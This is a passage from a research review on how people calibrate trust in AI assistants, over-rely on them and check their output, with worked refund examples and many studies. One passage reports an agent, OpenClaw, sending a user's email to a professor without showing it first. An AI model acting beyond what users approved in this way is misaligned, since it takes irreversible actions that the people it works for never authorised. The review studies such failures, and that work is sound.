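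In the studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. This may be because people can compensate for an error they can predict. For example, a worker who knows that version D always doubles the refund can halve it. Early experience also had a lasting effect, and systems that began badly and then improved earned less trust than their later performance justified.

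People rely less on automation when they are confident in their own ability. Lee and Moray's operators tended to choose manual control when they had little trust in the automatic controller and high confidence in themselves, and automatic control when the reverse was true. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way. Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system modelled on their own behaviour, even though it performed exactly as well as they did.

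The machines in these experiments each did one job, but a language-model assistant does many through one interface, so users have to judge how far its success at one task predicts its success at another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 American adults. Each participant did ten rounds of three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied between participants. The supposed AI was a script that answered correctly 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

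Participants carried their beliefs from one task into the next. Those whose final estimate on one task was 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Part of this could come from participants who gave high estimates throughout. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the analysis left out participants' own beliefs, which suggests that experience carried over too. In Lee and Moray's plant, by contrast, a fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A single interface may encourage people to form one opinion of all the functions behind it.

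Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over as irrational because the three accuracies were unrelated. That is true of their experiment but too strict for ordinary use, where a model that is good at one thing is often good at another, so some carry-over is sensible, though too much is dangerous.

Within a task, participants adjusted their estimates of the assistant's accuracy in the right direction, but only roughly half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The correct adjustment depends on how firmly a person held their first opinion, so the researchers asked participants beforehand what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Suppose a worker thinks an assistant is right 70% of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if she had seen it get seven out of ten answers right. If the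 next answer is wrong, the record becomes seven out of eleven, so her estimate should fall to about 64%. Adjusting half as far would leave her at about 67%.

Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy and their self-confidence both predicted who delegated. With self-confidence held constant, a 10-point higher belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21%. With that belief held constant, 10 points more self-confidence lowered the odds by about 14%. The balance between trust and self-confidence that Lee and Moray described therefore seems to hold for an AI that answers questions as well as for automation that runs pumps. The participants had an advantage over most users because they saw the right answer every time.

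People's impressions of a system can also change while the system stays the same. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which people gave feedback to a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. In the first, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which the system had tried to find human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, and others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Participants thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Those who had redrawn the boxes were also more likely to say that it had got worse.

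The second and third experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the words behind each choice. Here perceived accuracy rose over the rounds whether participants gave no feedback, corrected the classification, or both corrected it and chose better words, although real accuracy again stayed at 80%.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity, since people can disagree about which words matter more easily than about whether a box contains a face. But the tasks also differed in other ways, including how obvious the errors were and whether the system gave reasons. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between feedback conditions in any of the three experiments, although they write in their summary that feedback lowered trust in the image task. The evidence is stronger that perceived accuracy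 moved in opposite directions in two tasks with the same error rate. If this holds for assistants that write, a user may come to think better of one simply by reading more of its output.

### Whether more automation raises or lowers trust

More automation could raise or lower trust. A more automated system shows the user fewer intermediate steps, so it may look smoother than it is. It also leaves the user more exposed to errors. A worker could believe that versions D and E are equally accurate and still trust E less, because she can correct a wrong refund in D's draft, while E sends it straight to the customer.

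Automating later stages also makes distrust harder to undo. Lee and See point out that people can watch a system that displays information without relying on it, but they can see how a system acts only by letting it act. A worker who no longer trusts version D can still glance at its drafts while writing her own, but if she has switched version E off, she can't see whether it has improved.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al., 2025) is the most direct test. It gave 248 people an agent that writes a plan and then carries it out step by step in a simulated environment. The six tasks included exchanging currency, repaying a credit card, setting alarms and arranging a trip to Japan. The study varied whether participants could edit the plan, and whether they approved or corrected each action or watched the agent finish alone. Combining these conditions gave four groups of about 60. After each stage,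 participants said whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if the participant trusted good work or distrusted flawed work.

How involved people were made no significant difference to their general trust, as measured by a questionnaire at the end. More automation made them more confident in the work but no better at judging it, with calibration at about 50% for plans and 65% for execution in all four groups. Confidence was highest in the fully automatic group. It was lower in planning for people who could edit the plan, and lower in execution for those who handled the actions.

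A score of 50% is no better than participants would have achieved by trusting every plan, since three of the six original plans were correct and three were flawed. The results for the separate tasks imply that participants who could not edit the plans trusted about 87% of the correct ones and about the same share of the flawed ones. In Lee and See's terms, these participants' trust had almost no resolution. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were too plausible, since all were neatly structured and covered most of what the task required.

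Not every misjudgement in this count did harm. The plan for the credit card was imperfect, but the fully automatic agent got the right result 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency task, where the plan put two transactions into one step, the agent carried out only one of them, and every attempt with the unedited plan failed. About 84% of the participants who received that plan trusted it, and 54% still trusted the result after the agent had finished.

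Editing the plans raised the success rate on the currency task only from zero to between 10% and 13%. Participants also spoiled plans that had been correct, and success on the alarm task fell from around 92% to around 79%. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the error rates are out of date. The finding that participants failed to tell flawed plans from sound ones may still apply, because it depended on how the plans looked to them.

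Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied a more independent agent on more personal tasks. Twenty computer science students, all new to agents of this kind, used OpenClaw, an open-source program that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. They rated it from 1 to 5 after each of five tasks:

| Task | Perceived success | Trust | Wish to be asked before it acts |
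|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said they were concerned that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. Several had no complaint about the text, and one who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have waited for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which the user accepts the work as competent but regrets that the agent acted without permission. High stakes alone do not explain it. In the submission check, which mattered more for the students' grades, the agent only named a file and the student kept the final decision.

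The study cannot show whether acting alone lowers trust in an agent, because every student used the same agent and nobody used a version that stopped at a draft. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the drop in trust may reflect what the agent wrote. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that trust fell because the action was irreversible and someone else would see it, but they acknowledge that the email differed from the other tasks in several ways. When the students compared OpenClaw with ordinary chatbots, 14 of the 20 called it more capable and 18 called it riskier. A single question about trust combines these two judgements, which may be one reason why studies find no simple effect of automation on trust.

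The students' trust ratings dropped for one task but not for the others, which also seems to conflict with the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found. The two results are compatible if people form a general view of how competent an assistant is but decide separately what they will let it do.

### Why current assistants are hard to judge

To calibrate trust, a user needs some idea of how often an assistant is wrong. That depends partly on whether the assistant guesses or admits that it does not know when it cannot answer a question.

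Two assistants that know equally much can differ in how often their answers are wrong. For example, each might know the answers to 80 out of 100 questions. If one guesses at 12 of the remaining 20 and gets them all wrong, 12 of its 92 answers (13%) are wrong. If the other guesses at only one, also wrongly, one of its 81 answers (1%) is wrong. The first may even seem more useful, because it declines only 8 questions while the second declines 19. Someone who switches from one to the other and trusts it just as much will be badly calibrated, and the style of the answers may not reveal the difference.

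Workers also learn little about reliability from experience, because errors are rare and easy to miss. If 5% of version D's letters contain errors, there is a 36% chance that a worker's first twenty letters have no mistakes. If she notices only half of the mistakes, the chance that she sees none rises to 60%. Twenty letters without a visible problem are therefore weak evidence of reliability, but they still build trust. A missed error even adds to her trust, because she remembers the letter as a success.

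The system may change while a user is still learning where it goes wrong. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), a theoretical paper without new data, describes two ways this can happen. A chatbot with a memory adapts to its user, so by the 500th conversation it differs from what it was in the 10th. Its maker can also replace the underlying model without the user noticing. A worker who has spent months learning where version D goes wrong may then be applying that knowledge to a different system.

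## Reliance and over-reliance

Reliance means using or accepting what a system produces, as when the worker sends version D's draft. A user over-relies by accepting output that is wrong, or that they had good reason to check, and under-relies by rejecting or ignoring output that is right. For example, a worker under-relies if they distrust version D and retype a correct letter from scratch.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts it as over-reliance when a person delegates a task they should have kept. This form matters more as automation increases. With version E, the worker has in effect accepted the refund before the assistant has calculated it. Most experiments, though, count only the wrong outputs that people accept, because researchers can check these against an answer key. They don't count a correct letter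 that a worker sends unread, although she took the same risk as with a wrong one.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias and complacency are possible causes of over-reliance. Automation bias, or favouring a system's output over other evidence, can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on something wrong, and errors of omission, in which they miss something the system failed to flag. Complacency is monitoring a system less than its real error rate warrants. In the customer-service office, they might look like this:

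- Error of commission: the draft offers $92, the order in the next window shows that the broken lamp cost $46, and the worker sends the draft anyway.
- Error of omission: the customer mentions that the lamp gave her an electric shock. Version D usually displays a reminder to tell the safety team, but this time it doesn't, and the worker tells nobody.
- Complacency: after fifty good letters the worker stops opening the orders, although the assistant still gets about one refund in five wrong.

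Complacency does no harm when all of the assistant's drafts are right. A worker can also over-rely without being complacent or biased, for instance by checking a drafted refund against an order record that contains the same mistake. A count of accepted errors therefore doesn't show why people accepted them.

### Why agreement rates mislead

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of outputs that the user accepts. Suppose version D drafts 100 replies and gets the refund right in 80. The worker accepts 76 of the right drafts and 14 of the wrong ones. Her agreement rate is 90%, which looks reasonable for an assistant that is usually right. Separating the right drafts from the wrong ones gives a worse picture:

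- Over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs = 14/20 = 70%
- Under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs = 4/80 = 5%

If 80 of an assistant's 100 drafts are right, a worker who accepts all 80 and 10 of the 20 wrong ones has an agreement rate of 90% and an over-reliance rate of 50%. A worker who accepts 70 right drafts and all 20 wrong ones has the same agreement rate but an over-reliance rate of 100%. The agreement rate depends mostly on how workers treat right drafts, because there are four times as many of them as wrong ones.

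Some researchers instead report a single score for "appropriate reliance", the percentage of outputs that a person correctly accepts or rejects. The worker in the example scores 82%, but she would score 80% by accepting every draft unread. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance. The explanations did not measurably help them tell right advice from wrong.

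Researchers need to observe how much people rely on a system, because self-reports are an imperfect measure. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between self-reported reliance and following the AI's advice was only .425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behavior.

### Comparing answers before and after advice

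Accepting an output doesn't show that it changed anything, because the person might have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore compare people's answers before and after they see the advice. Suppose the worker writes down her own refund for each of the 100 complaints before she opens version D's draft:

| Her own answer | Assistant's answer | Cases | Her final answer is right |
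|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong (same amount) | 10 | 0 |

Schemmer's measures use two of the rows. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were initially wrong switch to the assistant's answer when it is correct, here 16 of 20 cases (80%). Relative self-reliance is how often people who were initially right keep their answer when the assistant is wrong, here 6 of 10 cases (60%).

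The over-reliance rate of 70% counts all 14 wrong drafts that the worker accepted, but the table shows that 10 of them matched a mistake she had already made. The advice led her to replace a right answer with a wrong one only four times, and it corrected her 16 times. Researchers disagree about how to classify the ten cases in which she had already made the mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the simpler approach, which counts such cases as over-reliance, and ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude them. The other two assessed whether the technology's influence on the final decision was beneficial or harmful.

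Keeping the two shares separate matters because a design can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested explanations that included examples. People who saw them switched to correct advice more often than people whose explanations only listed features. But they were less likely than people with no explanation to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong.

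These measures require people to answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected such an answer. In Version D, by contrast, the draft is on the screen before the worker has thought about the refund. Writing down an answer first may make people think harder, or make them reluctant to abandon it. Experiments that collect one may therefore understate over-reliance in ordinary use.

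### What a rational user would do

All of these measures judge a decision by its outcome. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this confuses bad judgement with bad luck. A person who follows advice that is 95% likely to be right has decided well even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The usual definition can also lead to contradictory conclusions. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they apparently should have followed it more. Yet researchers often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people followed it too much.

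Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

In the table above, the worker and the assistant disagree 30 times, and she follows it in 16 + 4 = 20 of them, so γ is 67%. Whether that is too high depends on what a rational person with the same information would do. Suppose 12 of the disagreements are about orders with several items, and the worker is right in nine of these and the assistant in three. The other 18 are about single items, and the assistant is right in 17 of these and the worker in one. A rational user who knew these rates would follow her own answer for the 12 and the assistant's for the 18, which is a reliance level of 60%. She would get 26 of the 30 right, and 86 of the 100 complaints overall.

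The rational baseline is the score from the better of two simple policies, always following the assistant or never following it. Here it is 80 correct letters. Combining the two sources well can add at most six more, and the worker, with 82, has gained two of them.

Guo and colleagues divide the missing four letters into two losses. If the worker had still followed the assistant 20 times but chosen the best 20 occasions, she could expect 85 correct letters. She therefore loses one letter, or 17% of the possible gain, by following the assistant too often (reliance loss), and three letters, or 50%, by following it on the wrong occasions (discrimination loss). So a worker with an over-reliance rate of 70% relies on the assistant only slightly more than is rational. A general warning to trust version D less would gain her at most one letter, and she would benefit more from learning which refunds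 it gets wrong.

Unlike the simpler rates, this benchmark shows whether people rely on the AI too much or at the wrong times. But it assumes that the person picks either their own answer or the AI's, and calculating it requires good estimates of how often the person and the AI are each right in each type of case.

### When the advice is almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"*, studied AI advice that was almost always wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. They chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent an answer. Participants could always decline to answer.

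In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the model. About a tenth of the requests to the model failed, so a second experiment used recorded wrong answers. In that experiment the difference was larger, at 44% compared with 3%.

The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. Participants in the paid conditions gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Studies 2 and 3 they had to request the advice, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically.

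| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, without money at stake, participants' confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when AI was available, while accuracy fell by almost two thirds. With money at stake, participants with AI asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

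Displaying the advice automatically rather than on request made little difference. This may be because participants in Study 3 requested it for an average of 5.3 of the six questions when no money was at stake, so the two groups saw almost the same amount of advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so someone who expected the assistant to be right 70% of the time would expect to gain 4 cents per question by copying it. When nothing was at stake, participants lost no more by answering wrongly than by declining. Much of this behaviour could therefore be rational by the standard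 of Guo and colleagues, given a mistaken but understandable belief about the assistant.

The design is better evidence of harm. Without money at stake, people with AI gave about a third as many correct answers as people without it, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been right. The design shows what happens when an assistant is wrong, but not how often people over-rely on one in ordinary use, where most advice may be right. It also cannot detect under-reliance, which is possible only when there is correct advice to reject. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether an assistant that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree.

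### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 people, that used seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a puzzle of this type, a lamp and a bulb cost $50 together, and the lamp costs $46 more than the bulb. The tempting answer is that the bulb costs $4, but it costs $2. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short justification.

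In the first experiment, participants opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People solved 46% of the puzzles without AI, 71% when the available AI was set to be right, and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Average confidence was 77% with AI available and 65% without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

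The 80% figure covers only puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot, probably often because they were unsure. Across all the puzzles on which it would have given a wrong answer, people followed it about 42% of the time. Someone who has to read version D's draft for every letter can't choose when to consult it, so neither figure applies directly to the office.

Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own judgement. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands a tool one part of a problem, such as a calculation, and keeps reasoning about the rest. They regard automation bias as a tendency to make specific errors, and surrender as a broader habit of dependence in which people stop deliberating.

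The experiments support the claim about behaviour better than the claim about thought. They recorded answers, confidence and use of the chatbot, but someone who considers a wrong answer and finds it convincing submits the same answer as someone who copies it without thinking. Participants also followed right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, so at least some of them were judging what they read.

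In the third experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Their accuracy when the chatbot was set to be wrong rose from 31% to 46%. But money and feedback also raised accuracy on a puzzle without AI, from 42% to 64%, so part of the improvement probably came from trying harder at the puzzles themselves. Even these participants were much more accurate, at 81%, when the chatbot was set to be right.

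### Judging AI outputs with AI help

When a chatbot gives one answer, the user can do little except accept or reject it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two types of help meant to keep people more involved. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. For each question, they took the most common answer among three people.

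One type of help offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. The other divided the question into smaller ones, answered those the model was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy barely changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

These averages don't show the large drop in accuracy on questions that the model got wrong when working alone. People without help answered 36.7% of these questions correctly, while people who saw the list answered 20.6% correctly. In the comparison that used the smaller questions, accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with it. On questions the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the list and 11.5 points with the smaller questions. In the list comparison, the model was wrong on about 35 of every 100 questions. People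 without help would have answered about 13 of these correctly, but people with the list only about 7. This loss is serious if the person is there to catch the model's mistakes.

The help also left people less to do than its designers intended. In a set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in answers to 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers. People who picked from the list also seldom chose the right answer when it was on the list but the model preferred a wrong one. In a set of questions about lying, they chose it 11% of the time, even though the display hid which answer the model preferred.

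Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused these differences. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each type of help also used a different model, so the two types cannot be compared fairly. The questions were sorted by the model's answers on its own, which sometimes differed from what participants saw. Still, the same pattern appeared with both types of help, and it resembles what Shaw and Nave found with a single answer.

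### Why open-ended text is harder to measure

Almost all of these measures need an answer that is either right or wrong. The refund amount in a reply to a complaint is such an answer, but the letter as a whole isn't. Suppose a draft makes eight factual statements and two are wrong, the refund of $92 and a promise that the money will arrive tomorrow. The worker corrects the refund but misses the promise. A measure that scores whole letters could count her as rejecting the draft, because she changed it, or as accepting a wrong one, because an error remains. If each statement is scored separately, her over-reliance rate is 50%, because she accepted one of the two wrong statements. Neither method measures whether the apology is too effusive, on which two good managers might disagree.

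Ibrahim and colleagues describe further difficulties. A user may accept an assistant's argument but not its recommendation, or the reverse. Over a long conversation, the assistant can also influence how the user frames the problem, with no single moment of acceptance to measure. Measures that need the person's own answer first are especially awkward here, because a worker who had already written a whole letter would have no use for version D's draft. Researchers can measure how much of the AI's wording remains in the final text, but this doesn't show whether the person was right to keep it.

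One way around the problem is to plant a definite error in an open-ended task. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants could use AI-written plans from which the researchers had removed one important step. The most complete plan for each event earned a $10 bonus. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to leave out the same step. The extra detail may have made this error of omission harder to notice, because a long plan looks complete.

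Researchers have also planted errors in work much like that of the customer-service office. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that Biro and colleagues had physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. But this method tests only for faults that researchers think to plant, and it leaves out matters of judgement.

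Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes instead, such as whether the user achieved their goal. By this definition, a person over-relies if they used the assistant and did not get the result they wanted. The definition works even without an answer key, but Guo and colleagues' objection applies to it more strongly. A customer may stay angry after an excellent letter or forgive a careless one, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the worker was right to send the draft.

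## When people check the output

Two workers may both send the letter that promises $92 for different reasons. One may have only glanced at the draft, while the other opened the order and misread the price. A reminder to check might help the first worker, but it is less likely to help the second, who already checked.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) defines verification as checking a response against one or more other sources. It distinguishes verification from reliance and from scepticism, which is recognising that a response may need checking. It also separates attempted from successful verification, because a person can look for a mistake and miss it. Of the 18 studies it summarises, nearly all measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism.

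Several common ways of checking output provide little evidence that it is correct. A worker can read a letter twice for tone without checking the $92 against anything. A programmer can rerun the test that came with a piece of code, but this doesn't check the cases the test leaves out. When a user asks an assistant whether it is sure, the reply comes from the same system that made the mistake. The assistant may correct itself, but if it repeats its answer, the user has learned little.

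### When a check is worth its cost

On the cost-benefit account, people check an output when they expect the check to save more than it costs. In its simplest form, a person checks if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output contains a mistake, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss if the mistake goes unnoticed, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a worker needs 2 minutes to compare version D's refund with the order, the comparison finds 80% of wrong refunds, and a missed one causes an hour of extra work. A worker who believes that 5% of refunds are wrong expects the check to save 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, so she checks, while one who believes that 2% are wrong expects to save only 0.96 minutes and doesn't. The break-even value of p, the share of refunds a worker believes are wrong, is c / (d × L) = 2 / (0.8 × 60), or about 4.2%. Both workers act sensibly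 given what they believe, and they may be equally conscientious.

The decision to check depends on how much of the loss the person deciding would bear. If the worker bears only 6 of the 60 minutes lost, she has no reason of her own to check unless she thinks more than 42% of refunds are wrong. Employers and courts can change this by changing who bears the loss. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

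Longer output can change all four terms. Suppose a sentence from version B contains one factual statement, which has a 1% chance of being wrong and takes half a minute to check. If the check finds 90% of mistakes, it saves 0.54 minutes on average, slightly more than it takes. A letter from version D with eight such statements has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one mistake, and checking them all takes 4 minutes. A worker who stays equally careful saves 4.2 minutes on average. If her attention flags and d falls to 80%, she saves only 3.7 minutes, less than the check takes. L may also rise, because a longer text can contain more decisions that matter.

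She doesn't have to check everything, though. If most of the risk is in the refund, she can spend her half minute checking that and skip the rest. The longer the output, the more it helps to know where an assistant tends to go wrong.

Version E changes L differently. Its reply has already reached the customer, so a check can prevent only the part of the loss that the shop can still reverse. If the shop can reverse only 20 of the original 60 minutes, a 2-minute check is no longer worth the time at an error rate of 5%. More automation can therefore make it reasonable to check less, even when mistakes are just as frequent and cause just as much loss.

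### Two tests of the account

The best-known test of this account is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path closely could find the mistake.

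| Change | Term affected | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of small, exit only | Higher c | Rose |
| Path highlighted on the maze | Lower c | Fell in large mazes, no clear change in small or medium ones |
| Path written as directions ("left, up, right") instead of highlighted | Higher c | Rose in medium and large mazes |
| Highlighted path turns blue after crossing a wall | Lower c, higher d | Fell to zero among 15 people |
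| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Higher L | Fell |

Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes too, but it did not. The other results fit the account well and help explain why earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. If following an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to follow it. The written directions were this kind of explanation, and people who received them accepted about as many wrong exits as people who received no explanation.

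Checking was easier in the maze task than it usually is with a language model, for two reasons. Participants had practised with the AI and learned after each maze whether it had been right, so they had some idea of p. Its errors were also easier to recognise, because a path through a wall is indisputably wrong, whereas an assistant can justify a refund of $92 as plausibly as one of $46. None of the changes in the table altered p, so these results don't show how people respond when an AI becomes more or less reliable.

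A later experiment bears more directly on p. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were right. Participants could question the chatbot, click a button to search the web or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

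Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to consult these sites, and people consulted them more often on questions they thought were hard for the chatbot. The account predicts both patterns if trust and perceived difficulty reflect a person's estimate of p. But whether the chatbot's answer was right made no measurable difference to how often people consulted the sites. People acted on their estimates, but those estimates were a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

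The trust result should be treated with some caution because participants rated their trust after the questions. Some may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found mistakes. The split between people who always checked and people who never did is also hard to explain if people weigh each case. A fixed rule could still make sense, though, because it saves the effort of deciding each time.

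Checking did not reliably help either. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy, but consulting another AI source did. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict, so a web search was an unreliable way to check an answer. Looking up the price of a lamp in the shop's own records would be much more reliable.

### When users misjudge the odds

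The reasons people give for checking or not checking match the terms of the formula. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Those who checked mentioned mistakes they had seen before (p) or work they were responsible for (L). Those who didn't check said they trusted the AI (p), their tasks were unimportant (L) or checking would defeat the purpose of saving time (c).

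About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This catches absurd answers but not plausible ones such as the $92 refund. Kelley and colleagues raise the same concern about errors that are hard to detect.

The main objection to the cost-benefit account is that users may misjudge p and d. They would then check too little, or check badly, even if they weighed costs and benefits correctly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that users overestimate what language models know, which would make their estimates of p too low.

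In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements of what must be true when a program runs. The programmers were right 74% of the time when an assertion was correct but only 49% of the time when it was incorrect, though they were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

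Underestimating p leads to too few checks, while overestimating d leads to too much confidence after a check. Suppose 5% of version D's refunds are wrong, and a worker checks one and finds nothing amiss. If her checks catch 80% of mistakes, the chance that this refund is wrong has fallen to 1.0%:

(0.05 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)

If her checks catch only 49%, the chance is still 2.6%. The check would also save only 1.5 minutes on average but take 2. Improving her method might help more than checking more often.

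Lawyers who submit invented citations are hard to explain on this account. A court can sanction them, and looking up a case is usually quick. Yet Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by mid-May 2026. The database doesn't show how common the failure is, because it leaves out the filings that lawyers checked.

The account fits these lawyers' behavior if they thought p was close to zero. But if researchers infer people's beliefs from their failure to check, the account can explain any such failure. A stricter test would record people's estimates of p and d before they decide whether to check. Neither the maze studies nor the experiment by Yazan and colleagues did this.

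### Checking an agent's code

Code can pass its tests and still be wrong, which makes programming a good setting for studying silent errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build six small Python functions with a coding agent. The agent put its code straight into the file, and participants could then read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass supplied tests before they could move on, and the instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

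Each participant completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two, it passed the supplied tests but contained a silent error. In the remaining two, it failed the tests and a comment identified the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their solutions had done, and then did the other three.

In one task, the function had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might miss this error, and so might a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

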